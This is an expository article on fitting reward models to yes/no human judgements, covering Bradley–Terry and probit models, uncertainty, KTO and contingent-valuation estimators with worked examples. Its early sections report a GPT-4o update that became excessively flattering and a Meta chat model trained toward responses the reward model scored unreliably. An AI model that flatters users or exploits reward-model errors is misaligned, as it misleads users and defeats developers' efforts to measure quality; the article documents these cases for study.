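# Estimating reward models from yes/no human judgements: parametric and nonparametric methods and their uncertainty

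## Yes/no judgements and the reward models fitted to them

A reward model is a function that scores the outputs of an AI system. For a language model, it takes a prompt x and a response y and returns a number r(x, y), with higher numbers for responses that people would judge better. No one has a formula for a tactful email or a good poem, so developers estimate the function from human judgements, each usually a single yes or no. This statistical problem is much older than the AI systems. In 1927 the psychologist L. L. Thurstone showed how to assign scale values to weights or handwriting specimens using only comparisons of two at a time. Since 1979 economists have estimated how much people value goods without a market price from their "yes" or "no" answers to a stated amount.

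### What the scores are for

The main use is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the stage of training in which a language model that already writes fluent text learns to write text that people prefer. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, lay out the usual sequence. People compare responses to the same prompt, developers fit a reward model to the comparisons, and a learning algorithm then adjusts the language model so that high-scoring responses become more probable. The algorithm's objective has two parts:

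maximise E[r(x, y)] − β · D(π ‖ π₀)

Here π is the probability that the model under training gives to each response, π₀ is the same probability before this stage began, and β sets how heavily departures from π₀ count. D is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

D(π ‖ π₀) = Σ π(y) · log[π(y) / π₀(y)]

The sum is over all possible responses, and it is zero when the two distributions are equal. If there are only two responses and training moves their probabilities from 50/50 to 90/10, the divergence is 0.9 · log 1.8 + 0.1 · log 0.2, or about 0.37 with natural logarithms.

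The best π for this objective is proportional to π₀(y) · exp(r(x, y)/β), so the ratio of two responses' probabilities depends exponentially on the difference in their scores. If two responses start out equally probable and one scores a point higher, its share of their combined probability rises from 50% to 73% with β = 1 and to 98% with β = 0.25. A one-point error in the estimated score has the same effect as a real one-point advantage, so it matters how uncertain the estimate is.

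Developers also use reward models to pick the best of several samples. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta does this for the chat characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. For each user prompt, a language model generates k candidate responses, and the developers keep the highest-scoring one as a training example if its score clears a fixed threshold. Picking the best response only requires ranking responses to the same prompt correctly, but applying the threshold also requires scores that are comparable across prompts. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026) points out that training on comparisons fixes scores only up to a shift that may differ from prompt to prompt.

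At Meta, one version of a chat model scored well on user prompts but performed poorly with real users. The reward model scored this twelfth version's responses above its predecessor's on 70.7% of prompts from user traffic, compared with win rates of 50–65% for successful versions. On prompts from internal testers, the win rate was only 43.7%. In a seven-day test on real users, the share of people who engaged barely changed (+0.05%), and the amount of engagement among those who did fell by 2.9%. Nie and colleagues conclude that training had pushed the model towards responses on which the reward model was unreliable, and they now keep win rates below 65%. One failed version is weak evidence for that particular limit, but it illustrates why a margin of error on each score would be useful.

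### Three ways of asking

A paired label records whether an annotator judges one response better than another. For example, the annotator might see two draft emails in which a student asks a professor for more time on an assignment, and answer whether draft A is better than draft B. In *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, a lecture from his 2026 course on RLHF, Lambert reports that almost everyone trains on paired rankings, which they reduce to one chosen and one rejected response. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the format's continued use to its simplicity and its easy fit with probability models of choice. The format has also spread to models that handle images as well as text.

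A single-response label judges one response on its own, such as a thumbs up or thumbs down for whether an email was helpful. Products collect huge numbers of these labels from their users, but they are hard to interpret. Meta's team trained classifiers to predict thumbs-up reactions and used them to select training examples, but found user signals noisy even after heavy filtering and still regards their use in reinforcement learning as an open problem. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an April 2025 update to GPT-4o that added a reward signal from thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, and the model became so flattering that OpenAI began withdrawing the update within days.

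Despite that episode, single-response labels can be useful for fitting scores. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) compared how well two reward models ranked pairs of responses, one trained on thumbs labels from unrelated conversations and the other on paired labels. The model trained on paired labels did better, but the gap became marginal above 100,000 samples. The comparison measured only ranking accuracy, so it does not settle whether people who click on a thumb want the same things as people whose job is to compare responses.

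A threshold label is a yes/no answer to a question that names an amount, such as "Is this draft worth at least 2 dollars to you?" The format comes from environmental economics, where a typical question asks whether a person would vote for a wetlands programme if it raised their taxes by 30 dollars. The questioner chooses the amount and can vary it from person to person. This allows a check on the answers, since the share of yes answers should fall as the amount rises. *Validity Without Ground Truth* (2026) applied this check to language models standing in for human respondents. The yes shares of Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra fell as the tax rose, reaching 0.00 and 0.08 respectively at 3,000 dollars a year. Claude Haiku 4.5 voted yes in all 600 of its first-round answers. When every answer is yes, the data show only that the hidden value is above the highest amount offered.

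### A hidden quantity and a cut-off

One model covers all three questions. In it, a person's opinion of a response is a fixed value plus noise. The investigator hopes to estimate the fixed value, and the noise is everything else that affects the answer. Economists call this a random utility model. Hanemann and Kanninen (1996) explain in *The Statistical Analysis of Discrete-Response CV Data* that respondents may know their own preferences perfectly well. The randomness represents what the investigator cannot observe, both differences in taste between people and errors of measurement.

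A person then says yes when the hidden quantity exceeds a cut-off:

| Format | The answer is yes when | Index |
|---|---|---|
| Paired | value of A + noise > value of B + noise | value of A − value of B |
| Single-response | value + noise > the person's own standard | value − standard |
| Threshold | value + noise ≥ the stated amount | value − amount |

In each row the probability of a yes depends on how far the fixed part lies above the cut-off, so that

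P(yes) = F(index)

where F is a rising curve between 0 and 1. F is the link function, and its shape follows from the noise. Normally distributed noise gives the S-shaped curve of the normal distribution, which Thurstone used. Noise from a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell with a longer right tail, gives the logistic curve when one independent draw is subtracted from another, and paired comparisons with that curve make up the Bradley–Terry model.

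The rows differ in what the investigator knows about the cut-off. With a threshold label, the cut-off is a known sum of money, so the estimated value is also in money. With a paired label, it is another unknown score, so only differences between scores can be estimated. With a thumbs-up, it is a private standard that may vary between users, and the label doesn't show whether the user was generous or strict. Hanemann and Kanninen compare the threshold format to a toxicology trial, in which the amount is the dose and the yes or no is whether the animal survived. Toxicologists never observe an animal's tolerance directly either, so they infer the distribution of tolerances from which animals survive at each dose.

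To get from answers to scores, most methods maximise the likelihood, which is the probability that the assumed model gives to the answers people actually gave. If zᵢ is 1 for a yes and 0 for a no, and pᵢ = F(indexᵢ), the logarithm of the likelihood is

Σ [zᵢ log pᵢ + (1 − zᵢ) log(1 − pᵢ)]

If ten people compare the two emails and seven prefer draft A, the likelihood is highest at p = 0.7. But those ten answers are only about 2.3 times as probable at p = 0.7 as at p = 0.5, where the drafts are equally good.

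The last step, converting p back to a score difference, depends entirely on F. A yes share of 0.7 corresponds to a difference of 0.85 on the logistic curve and 0.52 on the standard normal curve. Most of that gap is a change of unit, because the logistic curve is more spread out. At a yes share of 0.999, though, the differences are 6.91 and 3.09. Their ratio has grown from 1.6 to 2.2, so no single change of unit makes the curves agree at both points. The choice of curve therefore matters mainly when the yes share is close to 0 or 1.

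Investigators can therefore choose how much to assume in advance. A parametric method fixes the shape of F, as the Bradley–Terry model does, and estimates only the scores. A semiparametric method keeps the scores but estimates the shape of F from the data. A nonparametric method assumes only an order, for instance that the share of yes answers never rises with the price, or some smoothness. According to Hanemann and Kanninen, a fully specified model yields the most information but can be fragile if its structure is wrong, while a nonparametric one is more robust but yields less. Without a fixed curve, the average value is harder to recover than the median because it depends on the far end of the distribution, where there may be no data. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) states that the logistic curve is appealing because it gives a simple training objective, and that it does not capture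 every source of variation in preferences.

### Three kinds of doubt

Suppose a reward model implies that 70% of people prefer draft A. There are three reasons to be unsure what follows from this number.

Annotators disagree, and collecting more labels does not change that. If 70% of people prefer A to B, the next annotator still has a 30% chance of choosing B. Statisticians call this aleatoric uncertainty. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* lists ambiguous instructions, time pressure and cultural context among its causes, and notes that two reasonable annotators may simply differ.

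Uncertainty can also come from having too little data. This kind is called epistemic uncertainty, and collecting more labels reduces it. If the true probability of a yes is p, the share of yeses among n independent labels has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). At p = 0.7, that is 14 percentage points with ten labels and 1.4 with a thousand.

The remaining possibility is that the model is misspecified, meaning that no choice of scores would make it match the process behind the answers. If one annotator in ten clicks at random, for example, the yes share can never exceed 95%, however good the response. A pair with a true score difference of 6 on the logistic scale would then show a yes share of 94.8%, and a logistic fit to that pair alone would estimate the difference as 2.9. More labels would shrink the reported margin of error around 2.9, leaving the true value further outside it.

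These doubts are distinct in theory but hard to separate in a dataset. Whitehead, Haab and colleagues (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis of SBC Contingent Valuation*, discuss surveys in which the yes share rises with the price. They note that this apparent violation of the theory may be only sampling error. Their surveys average 71 respondents per price. With that many respondents, the observed shares at two neighbouring prices would differ by eight points or more about a third of the time, even if the true share were 35% at both.

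### How little one label carries

A yes/no answer carries one bit of information when both answers are equally likely beforehand, and less otherwise. If 90% of people would say yes, the expected information is less than half a bit. Whitehead and colleagues stress that a researcher using the threshold format learns only whether the value lies above or below one amount. A paired label shows which option is preferred but not by how much. Estimating the yes share for a single pair to within five percentage points, with 95% confidence, could take about 385 labels on that pair.

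Feedback data sometimes lack detail because developers discard it after collecting it. Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, note that Meta's Llama 3 team collected four grades of preference, from "marginally better" to "significantly better", then merged the top two grades and discarded the rest. *Granular feedback merits sophisticated aggregation* (2025) finds that the loss functions in common use similarly convert graded feedback to two or three levels before averaging it.

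Datasets rarely include more than one label for the same pair. *ResponseRank* (2025) uses MultiPref, which has four annotations per comparison, but keeps only one of them at random to imitate typical RLHF data. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) needed at least two labels per comparison, which ruled out many open datasets. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026), however, assembled four public datasets with several annotations per comparison, ranging from about 8,000 to 40,000 examples.

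Money probably explains much of this. Lambert puts a typical contract for human preference data at around half a million dollars, with much of the early batches thrown out. A fixed budget can buy a second label for an old pair, which reduces the noise on that pair, or a label for a new pair, which is just as noisy but covers a new prompt. Because a reward model shares its parameters across all pairs, errors in individual labels can average out, so spreading the labels thinly is a sensible way to get good scores on average.

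Collecting only one label per pair makes it harder to estimate how much people disagree. A pair that splits people 51 to 49 can receive the same label as one that splits them 99 to 1, so any difference the fitted model implies between them comes from the assumed link function and from their resemblance to other pairs. Even when developers have repeated labels, they may remove the disagreement before training. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) collected three to five judgements per pair, then excluded the 22% of samples in which conflicting annotators averaged out to no preference, on the grounds that they might add noise. This removed some of the most direct evidence of how much people differ.

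## Fitting a logistic reward model step by step

The Bradley–Terry formula can be derived from the noise model in the previous section, in which the annotator picks the draft with the higher sum of score and random error. Let the errors be independent draws from the standard Gumbel distribution, in which an error falls below t with probability exp(−e^(−t)). Write Δ for the score gap, draft A's score minus draft B's. Draft A wins when B's error is smaller than A's error plus Δ. Averaging over all values t of A's error gives

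P(A beats B) = ∫ exp(−e^(−(t+Δ))) · e^(−t) · exp(−e^(−t)) dt

The substitution u = e^(−t) turns this into the integral of exp(−u(1 + e^(−Δ))) from zero to infinity, so

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ)) = σ(Δ)

where σ is the logistic function. Thurstone's version has normal errors. If each has standard deviation s, their difference is normal with standard deviation s√2, and P(A beats B) = Φ(Δ/(s√2)), where Φ is the cumulative normal curve. Statisticians call this the probit model.

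Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, interpret the errors as differences between annotators. Each annotator has a fixed personal bias towards each response and would always give the same answer, so the randomness comes from which annotator sees the pair. They add that the same formula follows if all annotators share one opinion and each choice is itself random. A fitted probability of 70% could therefore mean that 70% of annotators would always choose that response, or that every annotator would choose it 70% of the time.

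### The loss and the training loop

The training loss is the log-likelihood from the previous section with its sign reversed. For one comparison in which the annotator chose response y₁ and rejected y₀, it is

loss = −log σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₀))

The model's probability that A wins is p = σ(Δ), and the label z is 1 if A won and 0 if B won. The derivative of the loss with respect to the gap Δ is p − z, so each training step moves the gap in proportion to z − p, the label minus the predicted probability. If the model gives A a 70% chance, z − p is +0.3 when A wins and −0.7 when B wins. These values average to zero when A wins 70% of the time, so the fitted probabilities settle at the observed win rates if the model is flexible enough.

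To build the scoring function, developers usually start from a language model that already writes text. They replace its last layer, which gives a probability for every possible next word, with a layer that outputs a single number. Training then goes as follows:

1. Draw a batch of comparisons, each with a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected one.
2. Run the prompt with the chosen response through the network, then the prompt with the rejected response through the same network, to get two scores.
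3. Subtract the scores and compute the loss.
4. Compute the gradient for every weight, which is (p − z) times the difference between the gradients of the two scores, and move the weights a small step against it.
5. From time to time, check how often the chosen response gets the higher score on comparisons held out of training.

Some annotators rank several responses at once. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) describes how the developers of OpenAI's InstructGPT split each ranking of K responses into K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so a ranking of four became six comparisons. Another method maximises the likelihood of the whole ranking, treating it as a series of choices of the best remaining response. Both methods converge on the true scores if the model holds, but the whole-ranking method has a smaller variance in large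 samples. The six pairs from a ranking of four are not independent, because a ranking that puts A above B and B above C must put A above C. A standard error that treats them as independent will usually be too small.

### What the comparisons leave open

Only score differences enter the loss. If h(x) is any number that depends on the prompt alone, then

[r(x, A) + h(x)] − [r(x, B) + h(x)] = r(x, A) − r(x, B)

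and no amount of data on responses to the same prompt can reveal h(x). The same thing happens in a sports league with two divisions that never play each other. Results rank the teams within each division, but the average strength of one division relative to the other is anyone's guess. In a typical preference dataset every prompt is its own division. A neural network will still output scores that look comparable across prompts, but the comparability comes from the network's starting weights and its tendency to treat similar texts alike.

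In theory, this does not harm reinforcement learning, because adding a constant to every score for a prompt leaves the best policy unchanged. But it does matter for a fixed quality threshold like the one Meta applies.

The size of the unit is also a convention. If the Gumbel errors have scale b, the probability becomes σ(Δ/b), so doubling both the scores and b leaves it unchanged. Developers set b to 1, which puts the scores in units of the annotators' noise. Suppose the true gap between two responses is 2, and b is 1 for careful annotators and 2 for hurried ones. The careful group prefers the better response 88% of the time and the hurried group 73%, so fitting the model to each group separately gives gaps of 2 and 1.

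This affects how far training moves the language model. If β = 0.5 in the previous section's objective and two responses start out equally probable, the first set of scores would lead to odds of about 55 to 1 in favour of the better response, and the second set to about 7 to 1. A developer who hires better annotators and keeps the old β will therefore get a more extreme policy.

### Eighty wins in a hundred

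Suppose 100 people compare drafts A and B, and 80 prefer A. The log-likelihood is 80 log σ(Δ) + 20 log(1 − σ(Δ)), and its slope is 80 − 100σ(Δ). Setting the slope to zero gives σ(Δ) = 0.8, so the estimated reward gap Δ is ln(0.8/0.2) = ln 4, or about 1.39.

The standard error depends on the curvature of the log-likelihood at its peak. A sharper peak gives a smaller standard error, because even slightly different gaps fit the data much worse. Here the curvature, called the Fisher information, is 100 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 16, so the standard error is 1/√16 = 0.25. The 95% interval for the gap is 1.39 ± 0.49, or 0.90 to 1.88. The logistic curve converts this to a probability of about 0.71 to 0.87.

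The probit model gives a gap of 0.84 with a standard error of 0.14. Its interval for the probability is 0.71 to 0.87, the same as the logistic model's, so the choice of curve hardly matters for this pair. The assumption that the labels are independent matters more, because labels from the same person tend to be correlated. If ten people had supplied ten labels each, the logistic model's standard error of 0.25 would probably be too small.

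The information one label gives about the reward gap between a pair is p(1 − p), where p is the probability that one side wins. This is 0.25 for an evenly matched pair and 0.0099 when one side wins 99% of the time. Estimating the gap with a standard error of 0.1 therefore takes 400 labels for the evenly matched pair and about 10,000 for the uneven pair.

### When the judges are unanimous

If all 100 people prefer A, the likelihood is σ(Δ)¹⁰⁰. It rises towards 1 as Δ grows but never reaches a maximum, so the maximum likelihood estimate is infinite. The information falls towards zero as Δ grows, so the usual standard error becomes infinite too. The data still give a lower limit on Δ, but no upper limit. A result of 100 out of 100 has at least a 5% chance only if p is 0.970 or more, which means Δ is at least 3.5.

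This is common, because a pair with only one label is always unanimous. If developers fitted a separate gap to every pair in a typical preference dataset, where each pair has one label, every estimate would be infinite, so something other than the labels on the pair has to keep the scores finite.

One option is regularization, which subtracts a penalty for large values, such as (λ/2)Δ², from the log-likelihood. This is equivalent to assuming in advance that gaps follow a normal distribution around zero with variance 1/λ. For the unanimous pair, the result depends heavily on λ:

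| Penalty weight λ | Estimated gap | Implied P(A beats B) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.4 | 96.6% |
| 0.1 | 5.2 | 99.5% |
| 0.01 | 7.2 | 99.9% |

With 80 wins out of 100, a penalty weight of 1 only moves the estimate from 1.39 to 1.31.

Stopping the training early has a similar effect. If the gap Δ starts at zero and each step adds 1 − σ(Δ), the average log-likelihood gradient for a unanimous pair, the gap is 2.3 after 10 steps, 4.6 after 100 and 6.9 after 1,000. It grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, so its final value depends mostly on how long the developers trained. Chowdhury, Zhou and Natarajan (2024), in *Differentially Private Reward Estimation with Preference Feedback*, analyse a procedure that combines both ideas by using each comparison once and projecting the weights back into a ball of fixed radius after every step. They designed it for labels that have been randomly flipped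 to protect annotators' privacy.

Shared features are the most informative of the three remedies because they bring in evidence from other pairs. Suppose 100 different pairs have one label each, and the drafts in each pair differ only in that one is polite and the other curt. If the score is a weight times politeness and the polite draft wins 80 times, the estimated weight is 1.39 with a standard error of 0.25, just as if 100 people had judged the same pair. The 20 losses keep the weight finite, but this protection fails if the network is large enough to rank every training pair correctly, because scaling up all its scores would then always raise the likelihood. Large reward models therefore still need regularization or early stopping.

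### Standard errors and error rates for linear scores

The politeness example extends to many features. Let φ(x, y) be a list of d numbers that describes a response, and let the score be the weighted sum θᵀφ(x, y). Zhu and colleagues have in mind a language model whose last layer is replaced while the rest stays frozen, so that φ is the output of the frozen part. Writing vᵢ for the difference between the features of the two responses in comparison i, the model becomes an ordinary logistic regression on vᵢ without an intercept. In large samples the estimate of θ is approximately normal, with covariance

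Cov(θ̂) ≈ [Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) vᵢvᵢᵀ]⁻¹

This is the inverse of the Fisher information, which is now a matrix. (Zhu and colleagues' more general formula, for rankings, counts each pair twice, so using it unchanged on paired labels would make standard errors too small by a factor of √2.) The score gap for a new pair with feature difference v has variance vᵀCov(θ̂)v.

We can use the formula to find where a reward model has too little evidence. Suppose we add four comparisons to the 100 on politeness, in which the drafts differ only in length and the longer one wins twice. The standard error is 0.25 for the politeness weight and 1 for the length weight. For a new pair that differs by one unit in both, the standard error of the difference in reward is √(0.25² + 1²), or 1.03, and nearly all of it comes from length.

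Zhu and colleagues also prove a bound that holds for finite samples. Let Σ_D be the average of vᵢvᵢᵀ over the n comparisons. When the comparisons cover every direction in which the weights can vary, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

√[(θ̂ − θ)ᵀ Σ_D (θ̂ − θ)] ≤ (C/γ) · √[(d + log(1/δ))/n]

The left side is the root-mean-square error of the score gaps over the pairs in the dataset. C is a universal constant, and γ is the slope of the logistic curve at the largest gap the assumptions allow. The error scales as √(d/n), so halving it takes four times as many labels, and doubling the number of features doubles the labels needed to keep the same error. Chowdhury and colleagues cite a proof that the squared error is at least of order d/n in the worst case, so no other estimator can improve on this worst-case rate.

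However, the constant in the bound can be large. For example, 1/γ is about 405 if gaps can reach 6. The covariance formula is more useful than the bound for calculating actual margins of error.

A small average error also does not guarantee good choices. Zhu and colleagues construct an example with four possible responses in which always picking the one with the highest estimated score loses at least 0.1 in expected reward, however many comparisons there are. The estimate for a rarely compared response is unreliable, and picking the highest score favours responses that were overestimated by chance. In the same example, if we pick the response with the highest lower confidence limit, the loss shrinks at a rate of 1/√n, where n is the number of comparisons.

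### Neural networks and sparse comparisons

Practical reward models are not linear, and they are trained on very few comparisons per response. *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2025) contrasts this with Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote between the answers of two language models. About 1.7 million votes there covered 130 models, or more than 26,000 matches per model. A reward dataset with N responses often has only N/2 comparisons, while estimating N separate scores takes at least on the order of N log N comparisons. The scores must therefore be computed from features, and the paper uses an embedding, which is a list of numbers that a language model computes to represent a text.

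They prove that a neural network trained on embeddings with the Bradley–Terry loss recovers the true preference probabilities as n grows. They measure the error by the KL divergence between true and fitted probabilities, with the logarithm capped so that it cannot become infinite. Up to a constant, the network's depth and a factor of log² n, the bound is

n^(−(1 + a)k / ((1 + a)k + d))

where k measures how smooth the true reward function is, a (between 0 and 1) how rarely preference probabilities come close to 0 or 1, and d is the length of the embedding. The proof also requires that training comes close to the best possible fit and that most of the network's weights are zero.

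The rate is very slow for realistic embeddings. With k = 2 and a = 1, a thousand times more labels would shrink this expression about sevenfold if d = 10, but by only 1.4% if d = 2,000. Real reward functions may depend on far fewer directions than the embedding has, and networks could then do much better than the bound. The theorem therefore shows that the method is sound in the limit, but gives little information about the error with 40,000 labels.

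The bound on the scores has an extra factor of 1/(p(1 − p)), from which Sun and colleagues conclude that annotators should compare responses of similar quality. This is right for estimating the score gap between one pair of responses. For estimating a shared weight, a larger feature difference Δ also makes the weight's effect easier to detect. The information about the weight is proportional to Δ²p(1 − p), which peaks at a score gap of about 2.4, where the better response wins 92% of the time. It falls to about a seventh of its peak at a gap of 0.5 and a fifth at a gap of 6.

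### Is the order enough?

Sun and colleagues then ask whether the Bradley–Terry model is necessary. To pick the best of several responses, a reward model only has to rank them correctly, a property they call order consistency. Any increasing transformation of the true reward does this, so the model's probabilities can be wrong.

This argument does not apply to reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, where the size of the gaps between scores matters as well as their order. Scores of 0, 1 and 2 have the same order as 0, 1 and 10 but lead to very different policies.

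The paper also proves that a model that agrees with noisy labels will mostly agree with the true order, but the guarantee requires labels with very little noise. Suppose the model matches 99% of the labels and annotators are right at least 97.4% of the time on every pair. The theorem then guarantees, at best, that the model orders 60% of pairs correctly.

One proposed alternative to Bradley–Terry is an ordinary classifier. Each comparison is split into two examples, the chosen response with label 1 and the rejected one with label 0. The classifier estimates the chance that a response wins against a random opponent, and the log-odds of that chance are the response's score. Standard classification software can fit this model because it doesn't use the pairing. If all responses face the same mix of opponents, the scores rank them correctly, but the gaps between scores differ from the true gaps.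 Suppose half of the opponents have a true score of 0 and half have 4. A response with a true score of 2 wins 50% of the time and one with a true score of 4 wins 74%, so the classifier's scores for them differ by 1.05 instead of 2.

The experiments compared three reward models: a small neural network with the Bradley–Terry loss, the same kind of network trained as a classifier, and a classifier built from decision trees. The researchers used prompts from Anthropic's datasets on helpfulness and harmlessness, about 42,000 for training in each, and responses from six language models. They simulated the annotators. An existing "golden" reward model scored both responses, and the simulated annotator chose the higher-scoring one with a probability that rose with the score gap along a logistic curve. By changing the steepness of the curve, the researchers varied the share of wrong labels from 5%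 to 38%. They also varied the number of labels from 5,000 to 40,000. To test a reward model, they used it to pick the best of 500 responses to each test prompt, then checked the golden score of that response. They repeated each setting five times, for a total of more than 12,000 runs.

The classifiers generally did better than the Bradley–Terry network, and their performance fell less as label errors increased. At the default noise level, they did better at every dataset size. The Bradley–Terry network did better when fewer than 10% of labels were wrong.

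The result is surprising because the simulated annotators followed the Bradley–Terry model exactly, with the golden scores as the true rewards. A wrong link function therefore cannot explain the network's poorer results. The cause may be how small networks fit noisy labels, or the single default configuration that the researchers used throughout. All three models were small and used fixed embeddings, so the ranking may not hold for a large language model trained end to end.

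In another set of runs, the simulated annotators compared responses to different prompts, which improved all three reward models. The gain was largest when the two responses to each prompt were close in quality, and it shrank when the researchers paired the best of ten responses with the worst. Randomly chosen pairs had quality gaps close to those in the similar-quality condition, which suggests that ordinary datasets could benefit. Comparisons across prompts would also link the separate groups of responses and determine most of the unknown constants h(x). But the simulated annotator compares a recipe with tax advice by subtracting two numbers, and it is unclear whether people could make such comparisons reliably.

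### Thumbs-up labels

For a single-response label, the judge's own cut-off c takes the place of the other response's score. With logistic noise, the probability of a thumbs up is

P(yes) = σ(r(x, y) − c)

The loss has the same form as before, and its negative gradient with respect to the score is again the label minus the predicted probability. Adding the same constant to every score and to c leaves the predicted probabilities unchanged. But if c is the same for every prompt, thumbs labels determine the relative level of scores across prompts, which paired labels cannot.

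Cut-offs differ between people. If this variation is unrelated to which responses people see, ignoring it compresses the gaps between scores, as random opponents do for the classifier. The error is more serious if generous and strict judges see different responses. Suppose two responses both have a score of 0, but one goes to users with a cut-off of −1 and the other to users with a cut-off of 1. Their yes shares are 73% and 27%, so a model with a single cut-off would estimate a gap of 2 between equally good responses. Estimating a cut-off for each user corrects this, but it requires several labels per user and some overlap in the responses users see.

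Kahneman–Tversky optimization (KTO) also learns from single-response labels, but with a different loss. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, based it on prospect theory, in which people judge outcomes as gains or losses relative to a reference point. The method trains the language model directly, without a separate reward model. Its implied score for a response is log[π(y)/π₀(y)], the logarithm of how much more probable training has made that response. Let

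p = σ(β(log[π(y)/π₀(y)] − c₀))

With the default weights, KTO's loss is 1 − p for a thumbs up and p for a thumbs down. The logistic model's losses would be −log p and −log(1 − p).

The reference point c₀, which takes the place of the judge's cut-off, is the KL divergence between the current model and the original one, so it does not come from the judges. KTO approximates it by pairing prompts with responses to other prompts in the same batch, averaging their implied scores and replacing a negative average with zero. Developers can give thumbs-up and thumbs-down examples different weights, for instance when one kind is rare. *MR-Align* (2025), which uses KTO to make reasoning models more factual, cites KTO's robustness to this imbalance as an advantage.

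Dropping the logarithm changes which labels have the most influence. The table gives the size of the push on the quantity inside σ:

| Probability the model gave to the observed label | Logistic loss | KTO loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.16 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

A label to which the model gives a probability near zero has the most influence under the logistic loss and almost none under KTO. Ethayarajh and colleagues point out that KTO therefore limits the damage from mislabelled examples, but that the model may also fail to learn from hard examples with correct labels.

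The p fitted with KTO's loss also can't be read as the probability of a thumbs up. Suppose 80% of judges give a response a thumbs up. The logistic loss is lowest at p = 0.8. KTO's expected loss is 0.8(1 − p) + 0.2p, or 0.8 − 0.6p, which falls until p reaches 1. With the reference point held fixed, KTO's loss has the same optimum for a response that 60% of people like as for one that everybody likes.

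KTO trained language models well in its authors' tests. The tests mostly used paired data, treating each chosen response as a thumbs up and each rejected one as a thumbs down, much as Sun and colleagues do for their classifier. The main comparison was with direct preference optimization (DPO), which puts the same kind of implied score into the Bradley–Terry loss. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, a 7-billion-parameter model scored 53.5% after KTO and 40.0% after DPO. The model still scored 50.0% when KTO used only one response from each pair.

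The researchers also tried KTO with the logarithm put back, which makes it equivalent to the logistic thumbs-up model with c₀ as the cut-off. The GSM8K score fell to 42.5%, and the score on a set of difficult reasoning tasks fell from 52.6% to 43.2%. These benchmarks count the trained model's correct answers, so they measure how well KTO works as a training method, not how well its implied scores match the share of people who would say yes.

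## Estimators for "is it worth this much?" questions

Each threshold label includes a price, so the answers can be used to estimate value in dollars. Environmental economists have long compared fitting a logistic curve with using estimators that assume much less.

### One question at a random price

The usual survey asks each respondent to vote once for or against a change, at a price drawn at random from a short list. Whitehead and colleagues report that economists regard this format as the best way to elicit values, because a respondent who believes that the vote counts and that everyone will have to pay has no reason to answer untruthfully. Some surveys add a second question, with a higher price after a yes and a lower one after a no. This narrows the range in which each person's value lies, but the first price tends to influence the second answer, and respondents have less incentive to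 be honest.

Because chance decides who gets which price, the share of yeses at price A estimates

S(A) = P(value ≥ A)

for the whole population. If no one's value is negative, the average value is the area under this curve:

mean = ∫₀^∞ S(A) dA

Each extra dollar on the price axis adds to the mean the share of people whose value is at least that high. The median is the price A at which this share, S(A), is 0.5. Hanemann and Kanninen argue that choosing between the mean and the median is a value judgement. A positive mean implies that those who gain from a change could compensate those who lose, while the median corresponds to a majority vote. With the mean, a few people who care a great deal can outweigh many who care slightly.

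Suppose a developer wants to know how much better one answer is than another. Four hundred judges each see both answers and one price, and say whether the better answer is worth that much extra to them. These invented data will serve for the rest of the comparison:

| Price | Judges | Yes |
|---|---|---|
| $1 | 100 | 80 |
| $2 | 100 | 55 |
| $5 | 100 | 60 |
| $10 | 100 | 30 |

The yes share should never rise with the price, but here it rises between $2 and $5, possibly by chance. The difference between the two shares has a standard error of about 7 percentage points, so if the true shares were equal, a rise of five points or more would happen about a quarter of the time. *Referendum contingent valuation estimates* shows that chance in how prices are assigned to questionnaires can also shift the estimated value.

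The developer now has four points on the curve but needs the area under the whole curve. The estimators differ in how they fill in the curve between and beyond those points.

### Logistic curves

The simplest parametric choice is a logit model in the price:

S(A) = σ(α − βA)

Maximum likelihood gives α = 1.129 and β = 0.192 for the invented data. The curve is symmetric, so its mean and median are both α/β, or $5.87.

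At a price of zero, the fitted yes share is 76%. The model therefore gives the other 24% of judges negative values, as if someone would have to pay them to accept the better answer. This may be correct if some judges think the "better" answer is worse. Hanemann and Kanninen advise survey designers to ask people at the start whether they like the change. If nobody dislikes it, the negative values are an artefact of the curve. This artefact makes the estimated mean negative when fewer than half of the respondents would say yes at a price of zero.

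A common remedy counts only the area to the right of zero:

truncated mean = ln(1 + e^α) / β

This formula gives $7.33 here, $1.46 more than the plain mean, which subtracts the area for negative values. Whitehead and colleagues repeat an objection that the truncated distribution no longer adds up to one. It does if the 24% of judges below zero are counted as having a value of exactly zero, and the formula is then a proper mean. Leaving those judges out would give $9.70.

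Another remedy is to use the logarithm of the price, so that everyone says yes as the price approaches zero:

S(A) = σ(γ − δ ln A)

The median of this log-logit model is exp(γ/δ). With γ = 1.171 and δ = 0.774, it is $4.54, which is below the $5 that 60 of 100 judges accepted. The mean is the median times (π/δ)/sin(π/δ) if δ is above 1, and infinite otherwise. It is infinite here because the mean equals the area under the curve of yes share against price, and that area has no limit. At high prices, each doubling of the price multiplies the yes share by about 0.58 but covers a price range twice as wide as the previous doubling, so it adds about 17% more area.

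The 95% interval for δ runs from 0.53 to 1.02, so a finite mean is barely possible. At δ = 1.02, the mean would be about 50 times the median.

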